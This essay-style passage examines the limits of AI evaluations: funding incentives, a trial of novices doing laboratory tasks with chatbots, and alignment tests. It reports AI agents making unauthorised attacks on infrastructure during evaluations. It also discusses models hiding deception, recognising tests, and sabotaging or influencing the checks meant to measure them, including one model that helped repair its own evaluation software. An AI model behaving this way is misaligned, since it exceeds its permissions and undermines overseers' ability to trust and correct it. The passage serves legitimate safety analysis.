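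Epoch AI's reply is convincing on whether society could afford better tests, but less so on whether the right people will pay for them. A developer gains from a benchmark that shows its model in the lead, but a new safety test may delay a release. Esposito and Zhang's economic model gives another reason to expect too little spending, since whoever pays for a test receives only part of the benefit. Public bodies such as AISI can make up some of the shortfall.

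However, no amount of money can produce an honest test that rules out a capability the model has. Harder tests can extend the inability argument only while the model lacks the capability. Once the model has it, a good test will detect it, and the developer will need a plan for what to do next.

### Trying it with people

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork about proxies by studying the harm more directly. If the worry is that a chatbot will help amateurs do dangerous laboratory work, they can give amateurs a chatbot and test whether it helps. In a randomised trial of 153 novices published in February 2026, 5.2% of those who could use AI models completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

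These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The AI models gave no visible advantage, but with nine successes in total the trial couldn't detect a moderate one. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anything from nine percentage points in favour of the internet to six in favour of AI, which would almost double the success rate. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the models people use at the end of 2026.

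Direct trials can still reveal things that written tests miss. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's biology tasks, but it was slightly less helpful in a trial with experts and still made critical errors that left plans unworkable. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but called this conclusion less clear than it would like. Anthropic has a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack with such weapons and which abilities they would need, partly because some of the information is secret. As a result, testers can't be sure which tasks an attack would require.

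The main weakness of trials with people is that they take months, during which developers release several new models. Expert judgement is much faster but harder to check. It therefore makes sense for a developer to add safeguards as soon as a model passes the easy tests, as OpenAI did with Astra, rather than wait for a trial to prove the danger. The developer can then use slower evidence to decide whether to relax the safeguards.

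### Tests of good behaviour

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can pass one either because it is well behaved or because it isn't capable enough to misbehave in the ways that matter.

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term risks of AI, compared safety research on weak systems to studying human medicine with only laboratory mice. He wrote that the systems of the time were not advanced enough to deceive and manipulate the people supervising them, so researchers could hardly test ways to prevent that behaviour. He expected this to be temporary, but feared that by the time suitable systems existed, companies would be deploying them too quickly for researchers to keep up.

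Stronger systems are also harder to test. If researchers change a model's training and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest or better at hiding its deception. Karnofsky also points to Volkswagen, whose engines switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could test the cars on roads, but nobody can safely test what an AI system would do with a real opportunity to seize power.

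The problem with mice has eased since then, because models now misbehave in ways that researchers can study. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of tests and that Astra never tried. But in September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests put the models in different situations, so both results may be correct. Together they are a good reason not to infer from one passed test that a model is generally well behaved.

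These tests may also cover only the easy cases. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post by an Anthropic researcher, argues that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to confirm because the models wrote down their bad intentions in their reasoning or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios, and people could still understand their actions. The researcher expects more capable models to hide misbehaviour better and to do work too complicated for people to check. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour during a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

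Optimists answer that developers can move from today's models to superhuman ones gradually. People can check the current generation, use it to help train and monitor a slightly stronger one, and then repeat the process, so the supervisors at each step only have to understand a system a little more capable than themselves. Mistakes needn't be disastrous, because developers can find a fault in one model and correct it in the next. On this view, present tests don't have to work for a far stronger system, because researchers will have replaced them many times by the time one exists.

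This is a good reply to the claim that tests on weak systems are useless, but it depends on how reliably good behaviour carries over from each generation to the next. If each step had a 99% chance of leaving no hidden fault, the chance of completing ten steps without one would be about 90%. At 95% per step, it would be about 60%. Developers can improve these odds by correcting the faults they find. The faults they miss are more dangerous, because a badly aligned model that helps build its successor could pass on its own aims or sabotage the checks.

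The steps also have to be small. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily, which supports the optimists. But particular abilities can jump from one model to the next, as when Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and Astra solved it every time. So a supervisor that is only slightly weaker overall may be much weaker at the skill it needs to check.

Developers already use models to help with testing, and these are not always older, trusted models. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software used to evaluate that same model, and to analyse the results, because it was under time pressure. The company saw no significant risk because it had found no sign that the model was pursuing dangerous goals. But it warned that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it, and that hurried staff might accept changes they didn't fully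 understand.

One way to reduce this dependence is to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that a more capable model can pretend better in a test but may be no better at keeping the pretence out of its internal processing. Another way is to train models with known hidden faults and see whether the proposed checks find them, which Karnofsky also recommended. If the checks miss a fault that researchers planted, a clean result on a new model is weak evidence that it has no such faults.
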